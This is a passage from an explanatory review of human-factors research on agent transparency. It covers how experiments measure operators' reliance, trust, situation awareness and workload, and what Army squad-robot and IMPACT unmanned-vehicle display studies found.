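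Experimenters would probably also test the designs differently. They might test the full screen by asking the leader what the robot is doing and why, and the short one by checking whether the water reaches the squad, so each design could do better than the other on its own measure.

### When "high transparency" means different things

Bhaskara found that displays labeled "high transparency" varied in content, which makes the SAT experiments hard to compare. Skraaning and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They argue that researchers must establish that the displays reflect the SAT model before asking whether the model predicts performance. They found inconsistencies even within single designs, where some displays showed content from one SAT level at another level or repeated it at several. They concluded that it would be premature to call the model verified or validated.

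According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the squad robot's display already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning in the Level 1 condition. The next condition added Level 2, which showed the top "motivator" behind the robot's actions. Comparing the two conditions may therefore reveal the effect of giving more reasoning, but not the effect of giving reasons versus giving none.

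In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The abstract of a talk by Rajabiyazdi, published by the Toronto group TorCHI, reports that different ways of implementing transparency led to contradictory results even in similar contexts. These findings are a good reason to doubt that transparency helps in general. They are weaker evidence against any particular display, because the effects of a helpful forecast and a confusing time stamp could cancel out in the average.

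Chen and her co-workers had in effect already replied in their 2018 article, where they argued that what an agent shows should depend on the operator's role in the decision, knowledge of the surroundings and individual characteristics. On this view, the displays differed partly because the operators had different jobs, and no fixed set of contents would suit every operator.

That is sound advice for designers, but it does not make the studies comparable. The reply also makes the model harder to refute, since researchers can explain any disappointing result by saying that the context called for something else. They could avoid this by predicting before each study which operators will benefit from which information. For the resupply robot, they might predict that showing the age of the ambush report will improve decisions only for leaders who cannot see the bridge.

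## How experiments measure reliance, trust and workload

To find out whether showing the age of an ambush report improves a squad leader's decisions, researchers first have to decide what would count as an improvement. They usually record whether each recommendation was right and whether the operator accepted it. Chen and colleagues attached a trust label to each of the five outcomes in their 2014 report:

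| The agent's advice | What the operator does | Type of use | Signal detection term | Trust label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts it | Proper use | Hit | Calibrated trust |
| Correct | Overrides it | Disuse | Miss | Distrust |
| Incorrect | Overrides it and makes the right change | Proper disuse | Correct rejection | Calibrated trust |
| Incorrect | Accepts it | Misuse | False alarm | Overtrust |
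| Incorrect | Overrides it and makes another error | Error | Error | Error |

A false alarm here has nothing to do with alarms. It means that the operator treated wrong advice as right.

The last row, in which the leader rejects a bad route but picks a flooded road instead, needs its own count. Counting it as a correct rejection would credit the display even though the mission failed, and counting it as misuse would hide that the leader spotted the bad route.

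The trust labels are the weakest part of the table because they describe an attitude but are based on a single decision. An operator who approved every plan without reading it would be labeled as having "calibrated trust" whenever the agent was right.

### Sensitivity and bias

The percentage of correct decisions mixes two things: how well operators tell right advice from wrong, and how readily they accept advice of either kind. Signal detection theory separates them, using two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of incorrect recommendations that the operator accepts. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d prime") and bias (c) are then:

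d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The same change in the proportion changes z more near 0 or 100 per cent than near 50 per cent. A rise from 80 to 96 per cent raises z by 0.91, while a rise from 50 to 66 per cent raises it by 0.41.

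An operator who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate has a d′ of zero, and d′ grows as the difference between the two rates increases. A negative c indicates a bias toward accepting advice.

Suppose an agent makes 40 recommendations, of which 25 are correct and 15 incorrect, and operators see them on one of three displays:

| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 25 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
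| Incorrect advice rejected, out of 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Decisions that were correct | 72.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| d′ (approximate) | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c (approximate) | −0.29 | −0.75 | 0.13 |

With Display A, the operator accepts 20 of the 25 correct plans, so H is 0.80, and six of the 15 wrong plans, so F is 0.40. Since z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.40) is about −0.25, d′ is about 1.1 and c is about −0.29.

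Display B raises accuracy by ten percentage points and nearly doubles sensitivity, entirely because users accept more of the right plans. The same number of wrong plans get through. Display C matches B on accuracy and sensitivity but lets only two wrong plans through. A squad in danger of ambush would much prefer C, but the difference shows only in c or the separate rates. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found Display B's pattern in real participants, who had more hits and higher sensitivity with a fuller display but no more correct rejections.

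When an agent is right more often than wrong, an operator who is unsure should lean towards accepting, so the ideal value of c is usually not zero. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the value of c that produces the most correct decisions is the natural logarithm of 15/25, divided by d′. That is about −0.47 for Display A and −0.25 for Display B. The operator with Display A is thus slightly too sceptical, and the operator with Display B accepts plans far too readily. With c at −0.25, the operator with Display B would catch 11 or 12 errors rather than nine, and would reject only one or two more correct plans. If sending a robot into an ambush is worse than a late delivery, the operator should be more cautious than these values imply.

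The formulas cannot be used when an operator accepts all or none of the recommendations of one kind, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* uses a common correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of recommendations of that kind. In the example above, an operator who accepted all 40 recommendations would then have a d′ of 0.22 despite not distinguishing between the two kinds, because the correction depends on n, which is 25 for one kind and 15 for the other. Small differences in d′ from short experiments therefore deserve little weight.

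Researchers also need enough wrong advice to analyse, which is partly why they made the agent in the same experiment right 75 per cent of the time. A participant who sees one bad plan in four has more reason to check than a soldier whose equipment hardly ever fails, so the experiment may overstate how many errors that soldier would catch.

### Trust questionnaires

Researchers also ask operators what they think of an agent, because operators' decisions do not show this. The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the statements express distrust, so Jian and co-workers reversed those scores before adding all 12 into a total.

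Mercado and colleagues used a modified trust questionnaire in their Army experiment. According to Bhaskara, it has people rate statements separately for four agent functions: gathering information, integrating and displaying it, suggesting or making decisions, and carrying out actions. Participants could therefore rate the agent as honest about the facts but deceptive in its recommendations. Mercado and colleagues analysed only the ratings for displaying information and suggesting decisions, the two functions their experiment involved.

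The original scale has weaknesses. Its developers tested single words but published full sentences, and reviewers for George Mason University's scale database could not tell whether anyone had tested the sentences. The developers also found that ratings of trust and distrust words were strongly opposed, and concluded that trust and distrust were two ends of one dimension.

Later studies suggest that trust and distrust are two related attitudes. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and their answers fitted two factors better than one. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, found the same in 503 completed questionnaires from six Army Research Laboratory studies, although these came from only 91 people. The questionnaire's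 wording may explain part of the split. The five distrust items come first and are all negative, and some people answer negative statements differently whatever they feel about the machine.

Scoring trust and distrust together or separately can change a result. Wright, Fiore and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which 20 people worked with an agent that classified people as possible threats. With a single score, trust was significantly lower when participants had to fill in the agent's missing reasons than when the agent showed what it had inferred from their input. With separate scores, the drop in trust narrowly missed significance and distrust did not change. The trust items tracked how reliable participants thought the agent was in all four conditions, while the distrust items did so in only one. However, perceived reliability is also an opinion, so the two measures can agree even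 when an operator is wrong about both the agent's reliability and how much to trust it.

Two experiments may produce different trust results simply because they used different questionnaires. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the Jian scale with one that Chancey and co-workers had adapted to Lee and See's theory, and found that the two scales measure different things.

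### Why a higher trust score is not enough

There is no rule for which trust score suits an agent that is right 25 times in 40, so an average of 5 out of 7 might be too high or too low. A rise from 4 to 5 could bring operators' trust closer to the right level or take it past that level. To assess calibration, researchers have to vary the agent's reliability and see whether trust rises and falls with it. They can also ask operators how often the agent is right and compare the estimates with the true figure, although *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites work by Wiegmann and co-workers in which such estimates did not match how people used a decision aid.

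Questionnaires are better at predicting what people expect to do. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), participants read short accounts of AI systems, such as a self-driving car, and rated their trust in the system and their intention to use it. Trust scores differed between good and bad systems. Together with other variables, such as age and whether the system performed well, they explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in intentions. However, participants in those studies never had to act on the advice, and each gave both ratings within minutes, which would tend to make the ratings agree.

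*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how much they actually depended on it. The average correlation between the two across people was low. When experimenters raised the automation's reliability, trust ratings increased twice as fast as dependence.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* found nearly the opposite. The automation's reliability rose for one group and fell for another, and participants' dependence rose and fell with it, but their trust ratings did not change. Participants gave their own answer, saw the automation's advice and then answered again. This let the researchers observe dependence directly, but it also let participants compare the advice with their own judgement, which may have affected their ratings. *The Relationship Between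 Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) examined the same relationship in an Army study.

Trust ratings still help explain operators' decisions, such as why some refuse to use an agent even though they understand its display.

Researchers also infer trust from behaviour other than acceptance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the available measures, treats a fast response to a recommendation as a sign of trust and a slow one as a sign of doubt. This inference can be wrong in transparency experiments, because a clearer display may let a sceptical operator check a plan faster.

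### Questions during a paused mission

Some experiments test directly whether operators understand the agent and its surroundings. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which researchers stop the simulation at unpredictable moments and ask operators about each of Endsley's three stages. They score the answers against those of experts who know the full situation.

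In the squad-robot experiment that Bhaskara reviewed, the simulation paused while the robot was dealing with an obstacle, and participants answered questions on each of the three SAT levels. Because every pause came at an obstacle, participants could in principle have learned when to study the display.

An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), questions operators while the task continues. Operators say when they are ready for a question, and researchers record how quickly and accurately they answer. The display stays visible, so operators can do well by knowing where to find information as well as by remembering it. This suits a control station, where operators can look up information, but overloaded operators can postpone the question until their workload drops.

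*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64 per cent. Both methods' percentages are probably too high, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no difference. Every failure to find a difference was also counted as a fault in the measure, though sometimes the theory that predicted the difference was wrong.

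Reviewers disagree about whether pausing a simulation to ask about situation awareness disrupts the task. Some concluded that it can harm performance and alter awareness, while others found no effect. In one comparison, six of 15 studies of SPAM, which asks questions while the task continues, found that the questions harmed performance or raised workload. None of the 11 studies of SAGAT, which pauses the task, found either effect.

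Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier than administering SAGAT, but it doesn't measure the same thing. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between these ratings and SAGAT scores. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people rate their awareness more highly after a success. An operator who has misunderstood the agent is also unlikely to report the misunderstanding.

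### Workload ratings

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the weighted version they also compare the six dimensions in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and choose the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a dimension becomes its weight. *Processing and analysis of portable EEG data for cognitive load assessment* gives the formulas:

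Weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Unweighted score = sum of ratings ÷ 6

Suppose an operator rates mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 70 (weight 4), effort 60 (weight 3), performance 40 (weight 2), frustration 50 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The weighted workload score is 66, and the unweighted score is about 52. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same version, weighted or unweighted.

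The index detects large differences in workload well. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviewed studies of a computer test in which people juggle several flight tasks at once. Across 19 articles, scores averaged 25.3 on the easy settings and 62.8 on the hard ones. Adding a line of reasons to a display changes the work far less, so an experiment with a few dozen participants could easily miss the added workload.

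Workload ratings can even move in the wrong direction, falling when people are given an extra task. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), drivers had to take over from an automated car, sometimes while doing a memory task. With the memory task, they reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and rated their own performance higher.

A single workload rating after a long mission can also hide one very hard decision among many easy ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* avoided this by giving participants five seconds after every mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10. These ratings made it possible to compare workload between missions on which the agent was more or less confident.

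### Second tasks, eye movements and pupils

Researchers can also measure workload by giving people a second task and seeing how well they do it. If a display takes more attention, the operator has less left for answering messages or, as in Lakhmani's experiment, spotting targets. But the second task adds workload, and people may neglect the main task to keep up with it, so researchers need to report performance on both.

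Eye tracking records where people look and for how long. It can show that an operator approved a plan without looking at the panel of reasons, which no questionnaire could reliably establish. But an operator can look at the panel without understanding it, and Moens and colleagues describe eye tracking as a measure of perception only. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation.

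An operator might look less at an agent because they trust it or because they have given up on it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* cites earlier work suggesting that people who trust automation more look at it less.

Pupils tend to widen with mental effort. *Cognition in the cockpit*, a study of pilot training, measured the change in pupil diameter during a task as a proportion of a baseline diameter. Light also affects pupils, so the researchers took the baseline from the last ten seconds of each task, when the screen lighting was still that of the simulator. Light would also affect the measurements in a transparency experiment if the display with more information were brighter.

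Pupil size and workload ratings do not always agree. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes one study of older adults in which pupil responses correlated with NASA-TLX ratings, and another, using the video game *Pong*, in which pupils widened most at moderate difficulty. In *Pong*, a small pupil could mean that the game was easy or that the player had stopped trying. In *Using Task-Evoked Pupillary Response to Predict Clinical Performance during a Simulation Training*, larger changes in pupil size were associated with lower ratings of time pressure. Wider pupils with unchanged ratings therefore do not show that the display added workload that participants did not report, and such workload is still possible when neither measure changes.

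## Displaying a squad robot's goals, reasons and predictions

An agent stores its plan as coordinates, costs and probabilities. Before an operator can use them, a designer has to decide what to show and how to show it. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), an Army report, reviews the options.

Plans are relatively easy to display, because a line on a map shows a route and a colour can show progress along it. In one command display, platoons are yellow while moving and red while returning to base. Size and opacity can show how well a vehicle suits a job. One Army planning display drew faster vehicles larger, and made an icon fainter when the agent had uncertain information about that vehicle. Operators have to learn such codes, because a large truck icon could just as easily mean a heavy truck as a fast one.

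Reasons are harder to draw because they usually involve a trade-off. Cha and colleagues describe a route planner that lets users balance speed, stealth and safety. In one version, users blend red, green and blue "paint". In another, they move three sliders that always add up to 100, so raising one lowers the others. Users found the paint most appealing and easiest to use, but that doesn't show that it led them to better routes.

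Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed a more systematic approach, ecological interface design, for complex systems such as industrial plants. The designer identifies the system's limits and draws each one as a shape or region that changes when the limit does. The operator can then see a problem instead of calculating it.

A display for drone swarms does this with battery charge. It shades the ground each drone can still cover and leaves the rest blank. A yellow line means a drone can reach its next waypoint but cannot get home, and a red line means it cannot reach the waypoint. If the screen showed only a percentage, the operator would have to work this out from the distance and the rate of power use. In a petrochemical study that Cha and colleagues cite, operators with an ecological display performed better and diagnosed faults better than those with the existing display.

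The approach works best for physical limits. A robot's preference for arriving on time over saving fuel has no natural visual form, so its designers have to use icons instead.

### One decision on the robot's panel

The Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated supply robot that accompanies an infantry squad, has to convey such preferences to soldiers who could come under fire at any moment. Its designers therefore built an "at a glance" panel in the upper left corner of the screen. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, they tested the icons on users first. The rest of the screen shows the robot's position, its resources, nearby events and what its software infers the squad is doing.

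Suppose the soldiers crawl under a fallen tree. The robot's sensors detect people lying down, and its software classifies this as crossing an obstacle. The software ranks competing "motivators", such as reaching the rally point on time and saving energy for later tasks. Time ranks first, so the robot plans the quickest way round the tree and estimates the resources the detour will use.

The panel would show this decision as three icons. The first stands for going round the obstacle, and the second for time, the top motivator. The third is a battery with red squares beside it, each representing one level of charge. A solid square means the robot will lose that level, and a faint square means it might. One of each means the detour will use one level of charge and may use two.

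Cha and colleagues point out that the panel shows users the current motivator but not the weight of the others, and they suggest making those weights available on request. Without them, a soldier who sees the icon for time cannot tell whether saving energy mattered almost as much or hardly at all.

### The first display study

An earlier version of the display looked quite different. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested it on 45 college students in three groups of 15. The students watched a vehicle icon travel across a map in six scenarios and answered questions along the way.

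The first group saw four icons that turned green, yellow or red to show the state of the robot's sensing, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The second group also saw map zones for shelling, communications and terrain, coloured red for a hazard and green for an advantage. The third group saw all of this plus a second set of icons showing the robot's predicted resources at the end of the route. Faint colours marked uncertain information.

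| | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on which resources were green | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Score on why resources had fallen | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before and after | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38 | 37 | 41 |

Students without the zones had no way of knowing why a resource had fallen, which makes the zones' benefit in the second row look large. Boyce and colleagues thought it unfair to count such questions, so they removed three of them from the comparison of all groups, and they dropped a fourth for statistical reasons. The groups differed significantly on the remaining four questions taken together (p = .014), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two groups on any question. The group averages were 78, 78 and 76 per cent. A separate comparison of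 the two groups that had zones, using six questions, found no significant difference (p = .978).

The study was a poor test of predictions, because none of its eight questions was directly about what would happen next. When the researchers asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 students in the third group named the current status icons and none named the predicted ones. The students may have ignored the predictions because they had no use for them.

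Trust rose only in the second group. The change in trust differed just significantly across the groups (p = .045), but again no two groups differed significantly from each other, and a second trust questionnaire showed no such pattern. Cha and colleagues later wrote that the second group trusted the robot more than the other two, which is a stronger claim than the results support. Workload did not differ significantly either. Boyce and colleagues considered the sample too small and recommended treating the experiment as a pilot.

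### Adding predictions, then uncertainty

The third group in that study had received predictions and uncertainty together, so nobody could tell whether one had cancelled out the other. The next experiment separated them and used the redesigned panel. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 participants monitor the robot while watching a virtual environment for threats. Each participant used four displays, in an order that varied from person to person:

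- Level 1 showed the robot's goal, location and resources, and what it had detected about its surroundings and the squad.
- Levels 1+2 added the top motivator.
- Levels 1+2+3 added predictions, such as the resources the robot would use and the time it would take to arrive.
- Levels 1+2+3+U added uncertainty, using faint squares for possible losses and shaded areas around events on the map.

Participants understood the reasons for the robot's actions better when the display added predictions (Levels 1+2+3) than when it showed only Levels 1+2. With the added predictions, they also predicted the robot's future state better than with either of the simpler displays. Their knowledge of what the robot was currently doing did not differ between displays.

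*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives effect sizes (η²) of .061 and .066 for these gains in awareness, but does not make clear which figure belongs to which result. η² is the share of the variation in scores associated with the difference between displays, here about 6 or 7 per cent. Trust was also highest with Levels 1+2+3, significantly above both simpler displays (η² = .097). Neither workload nor rated usability differed between the displays.

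People unsurprisingly predict better when the prediction is on the screen. The gain in understanding is more interesting because both displays gave the same motivator. Seeing that a detour would drain the battery may have helped participants work out why the robot had taken or avoided it. Published summaries of the experiment mention no gain from adding the motivator alone. One possible reason is that the Level 1 display already showed the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning.

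The rise in trust is hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues note in their 2022 report that participants found the robot more trustworthy although its reliability had not changed, so the fuller displays may have corrected a lack of trust or led participants to trust the robot too much.

Adding uncertainty information to the display brought no further gain, but accounts of the result differ. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports no extra benefit and a slight, non-significant fall in trust. Cha and colleagues write that uncertainty seemed to erase the earlier gains, because scores with the fullest display were not significantly better than scores with the simpler ones. Both accounts can fit the same data, because a score that falls between two others may not differ significantly from either, so the lack of a significant difference does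 not show that the gains disappeared. Participants also had no decision to make that might have depended on the uncertainty information.

*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) had already reported that trust and awareness were best when the display included predictions. Cha and colleagues cite both papers for the same experiment, so the agreement between them is not a replication.

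### When the robot makes mistakes

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested the effects of robot errors by having the robot misclassify what the soldiers were doing in some sessions. For example, when the soldiers got down to crawl under an obstacle, the robot classified them as taking cover from enemy fire and began evasive manoeuvres instead of going round the obstacle.

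The panel always showed the robot's goal, reason and predicted outcome. In half the conditions, a second panel below it added the logic behind each of these, such as the detection of soldiers lying down or the energy a move would use. Participants looked out for targets while watching the squad and the robot cross a simulated training course.

Neither the extra panel nor the robot's errors affected target detection, workload or situation awareness. But according to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants who had seen an error trusted the robot less and kept rating it as less reliable even after it stopped making mistakes. Those ratings slowly recovered, but participants' confidence in them stayed low for the rest of the trials.

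Some of this caution was reasonable. Someone who has seen the robot confuse crawling with taking cover knows it could make that mistake again, even after a run of correct moves.

The extra panel raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information. This makes sense, since the panel showed some of what the robot had detected.

Both displays in the experiment gave the robot's reasons, but one gave them in more detail. The experiment therefore did not compare reliability with reasoning, although the title of the laboratory's article suggests it did. A robot that explained nothing might have lost more trust after the same error.

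In a 2022 experiment, Wright and colleagues varied a robot's communication style. The robot searched a building while participants kept lookout, and it asked them to check its assessments of people nearby. After a participant answered, the robot said that it agreed or disagreed in the non-directive style, but didn't reply in the directive style.

Communication style made no difference to trust or situation awareness, but the extra reply may have taken attention away from the lookout task. Participants in the non-directive group correctly identified 59 per cent of the people entering the area, compared with 73 per cent in the directive group, though this difference was not significant (p = .12). In heavy traffic, the non-directive group took significantly longer to identify someone dangerous (6 seconds compared with 4, p = .022). With only 32 participants, the researchers interpreted effect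 sizes rather than statistical significance.

### Watching without being able to intervene

In the three squad-robot experiments, participants watched the robot and answered questions about it, but their task did not include overruling it. In the 2022 experiment they could correct the robot's assessments, but their answers did not affect what happened next.

These studies cannot show whether a display improves reliance, because participants neither accepted nor rejected advice and the researchers had no hits or correct rejections to count. A soldier who understands the robot better might stop it when it mistakes crawling for taking cover, or might leave it alone because "taking cover from fire" sounds like a good reason for evasive action. The trust ratings do not show whether reliance improved either, since people's trust in automation often does not match how much they depend on it.

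The workload results are also less reassuring than they seem. Cha and colleagues describe the task in the third experiment as requiring very little effort, and think this probably explains why workload, performance and awareness did not change. A soldier who is moving under fire and has to decide whether to halt the robot may not have attention to spare for another panel.

A stop button would allow a better test. The robot could begin evasive manoeuvres in every trial, with real gunfire in some and soldiers only crawling in others. Stopping the robot would be right only when there was no gunfire, so researchers could see whether the display helped people tell the two situations apart. In 2018 the laboratory planned to add controls to the panel, including one for changing the priority of the robot's constraints.

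## Choosing between an agent's plans for unmanned vehicles

Unlike the squad-robot studies, the IMPACT project's transparency experiments required participants to accept or reject an agent's advice. Each participant played an operator defending a base with two drones, two ground vehicles and two unmanned boats. A simulated commander issued missions. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup, and the participant chose between them.

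Plan A was the right choice in five missions out of eight. In the other three, Plan B was better because of information the participant had been sent but the agent didn't have, such as a change in what the commander wanted. According to Bhaskara, four messages arrived before each mission. They could be patrol reports, vehicle updates or intelligence from the commander, and only two of the four mattered to the choice.

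The agent was a simulation, and researchers could quickly change how much information it displayed. The participants were college students. The IMPACT control station built for trained military personnel is a separate and much larger system.

### One mission on the first display

Suppose the commander orders a search for a friendly boat. Plan A sends a fast drone with a narrow camera view, and Plan B sends a slower drone with a wider one. Two of the four messages are irrelevant. The third reports fog near the search area. The fourth says the commander now cares more about searching the whole sector than about getting there early. That makes Plan B the right choice, but the agent has not received the message and still recommends Plan A.

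Mercado and colleagues tested three displays, which would show this mission as follows:

- The Level 1 display has the vehicles and their routes on a map, with a short label for the plan.
- The Levels 1+2 display adds the agent's reasons. A text box covers factors such as speed, coverage and the environment, and a round chart called a sprocket has a wedge for each factor.
- The fullest display adds what the agent is unsure about. The wedge for speed and the drone's icon become see-through, and a line of text warns, "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

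With only the map, the participant has to remember which drone has the better camera and connect that with the commander's message. The sprocket makes the conflict easier to spot because a large wedge for speed and a small one for coverage would show that the agent is still planning for an early arrival. The see-through wedge gives a second reason to doubt Plan A, since fog might take away its main advantage, speed.

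### More rejections of bad plans, and more trust

Participants made better decisions with the fuller displays. In the table, the rates for the two fuller displays come from Bhaskara's review, and the Level 1 rates are calculated from the differences given there. The last three rows are calculated from the rates, so they are approximate.

| | Level 1 | Levels 1+2 | All three levels, with uncertainty |
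|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (correct plans accepted) | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejections (wrong plans rejected) | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All decisions that were correct | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| How often participants chose Plan A | 64% | 67% | 63% |

An operator who approved every recommendation without reading it would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. Participants with the Level 1 display did only about six percentage points better, even though they had received the messages they needed. They accepted 45 per cent of the wrong plans, compared with 33 per cent when the display showed the agent's reasons and 19 per cent with the fullest display.

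Adding reasons to the display significantly increased both hits and correct rejections. The fullest display significantly raised correct rejections by a further 14 points but left hits almost unchanged. Participants had not simply become more suspicious of the agent, because they would then have rejected more of the good plans too, and hits would have fallen.

Participants chose Plan A about as often with the most detailed display as with the least detailed one, so measuring only how often people followed the agent would have shown almost no effect.

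Participants also trusted the agent's suggestions and decisions more with the fullest display than with Level 1. Trust with the middle display did not differ significantly from trust with either of the others. Trust rose even though participants were overruling more of the agent's bad plans, which makes sense if they trusted the agent more for showing its uncertainty. Trust in how the agent analysed information did not change. Participants found both fuller displays more usable than the Level 1 display, and response time and workload did not differ significantly between the three.

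The cause of the final 14-point gain is less clear. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes the fullest display as adding predictions, including uncertainty about them. Bhaskara's review gives only statements or symbols of uncertainty as examples from the same display, and says that uncertainty made participants question the agent. That may be right, but if the display added predictions and uncertainty information at the same time, the experiment cannot show which helped or whether participants needed both.

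### Separating predictions from uncertainty

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) tried to separate them in a follow-up experiment with a redesigned screen. They also evaluated the design with a focus group and quick "flash" tests. Most of the information about the agent's thinking now appeared as text and sliding bars in its own area below the map.

One mission was a search for a man, using a drone named Hawk and a ground vehicle named Panther. The three displays built up as follows:

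- Levels 1+2 gave reasons for each plan, for example that Hawk was the fastest drone and that Panther could avoid pedestrians. It also showed how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage.
- Levels 1+2+3 added how well the agent expected each plan to do on those four measures, and a prediction that Hawk would arrive first.
- Levels 1+2+3+U added that the agent did not know how long the search would take, and that it was assuming a short one.

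The last line is more useful than a bare warning because it gives the operator an assumption to check. If a patrol has just reported that the man is hiding, the search will probably not be short, and a plan that saves fuel may be better than one that arrives first.

Students had the highest rates of both hits and correct rejections with +U. In a summary of the two experiments, the researchers say both rates were significantly higher with +U than with Levels 1+2, but they give no figures. Bhaskara notes that the 2016 paper also did not report the statistics behind its results for hits. Without those numbers, it is hard to judge how large the gains were or how many wrong plans the students still accepted.

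The evidence also doesn't establish whether showing uncertainty helped. The significant difference that the researchers describe is between +U and Levels 1+2, and those displays differ in both predictions and uncertainty. Isolating the effect of uncertainty requires comparing +U with Levels 1+2+3. +U had the highest scores, but the researchers do not describe its lead in that comparison as significant. Bhaskara, reviewing the 2016 paper, could not tell whether adding predictions or uncertainty had improved hits significantly beyond what reasons alone achieved. The follow-up had the right conditions to answer the question that Mercado and colleagues left open, but its published results do not answer it.

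In the later journal article, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) describe the three conditions as basic information, then added reasoning, then added uncertainty, with no separate step for predictions. On that description, the experiment would look much more like the first one, and someone who read only the abstract would not know that the follow-up was meant to isolate predictions. The article reports the same broad pattern of better performance and better-calibrated trust, with no significant rise in workload.

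Students took longer to decide in the follow-up, and significantly longer with +U than with Levels 1+2. The 2020 article describes the delay as small and attributes it to extra reading. Mercado and colleagues had found no such delay. The new layout may have contributed, since participants had to look back and forth between the map and the panel below it, and each extra line of text gave them more to look at in the panel.

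Students scored best with the +U display but rated it the least usable, so a designer who chose by user preference would have rejected it. They rated the Levels 1+2+3 display the most usable. They trusted the agent's analysis most with +U, but trusted its suggestions most with Levels 1+2+3.

The Army team's 2018 review calls the follow-up a replication, which is fair for the general result that fuller displays led to better choices. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found an overall trend in the same direction across 17 experiments. But the follow-up could not replicate the benefit of giving reasons, because it had no Level 1 display to compare with. Both experiments compared reasons alone with reasons plus predictions and uncertainty. For the added information, Mercado and colleagues found a clear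 gain in correct rejections and hardly any in hits, while the researchers describe significant gains in both for the follow-up.

### A critical agent and a complimentary one

How an agent phrases its advice can also change what people think of it. In a small study, *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017) compared a critical agent with a complimentary one at different levels of transparency. Participants thought better of the critical agent and trusted it more at every level. The effect was strongest when the agent revealed little about its reasoning.

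One explanation is that when an agent gives people few reasons to examine, they judge it by its manner, and a critical manner suggests that it has considered the options carefully. But an agent can sound critical about good and bad plans alike, so trust based on tone wouldn't help people tell them apart. The main reported findings concern trust and perception, so they don't establish that participants made better choices with the critical agent.

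The result makes the trust ratings in the two larger experiments harder to interpret. A statement that fog might affect a vehicle's speed gives the operator information about the plan, but it also makes the agent sound more careful, which could explain some of the extra trust that Mercado and colleagues measured. Tone is much less likely to explain the extra correct rejections, because sounding careful in every mission would not show participants which plans to reject.

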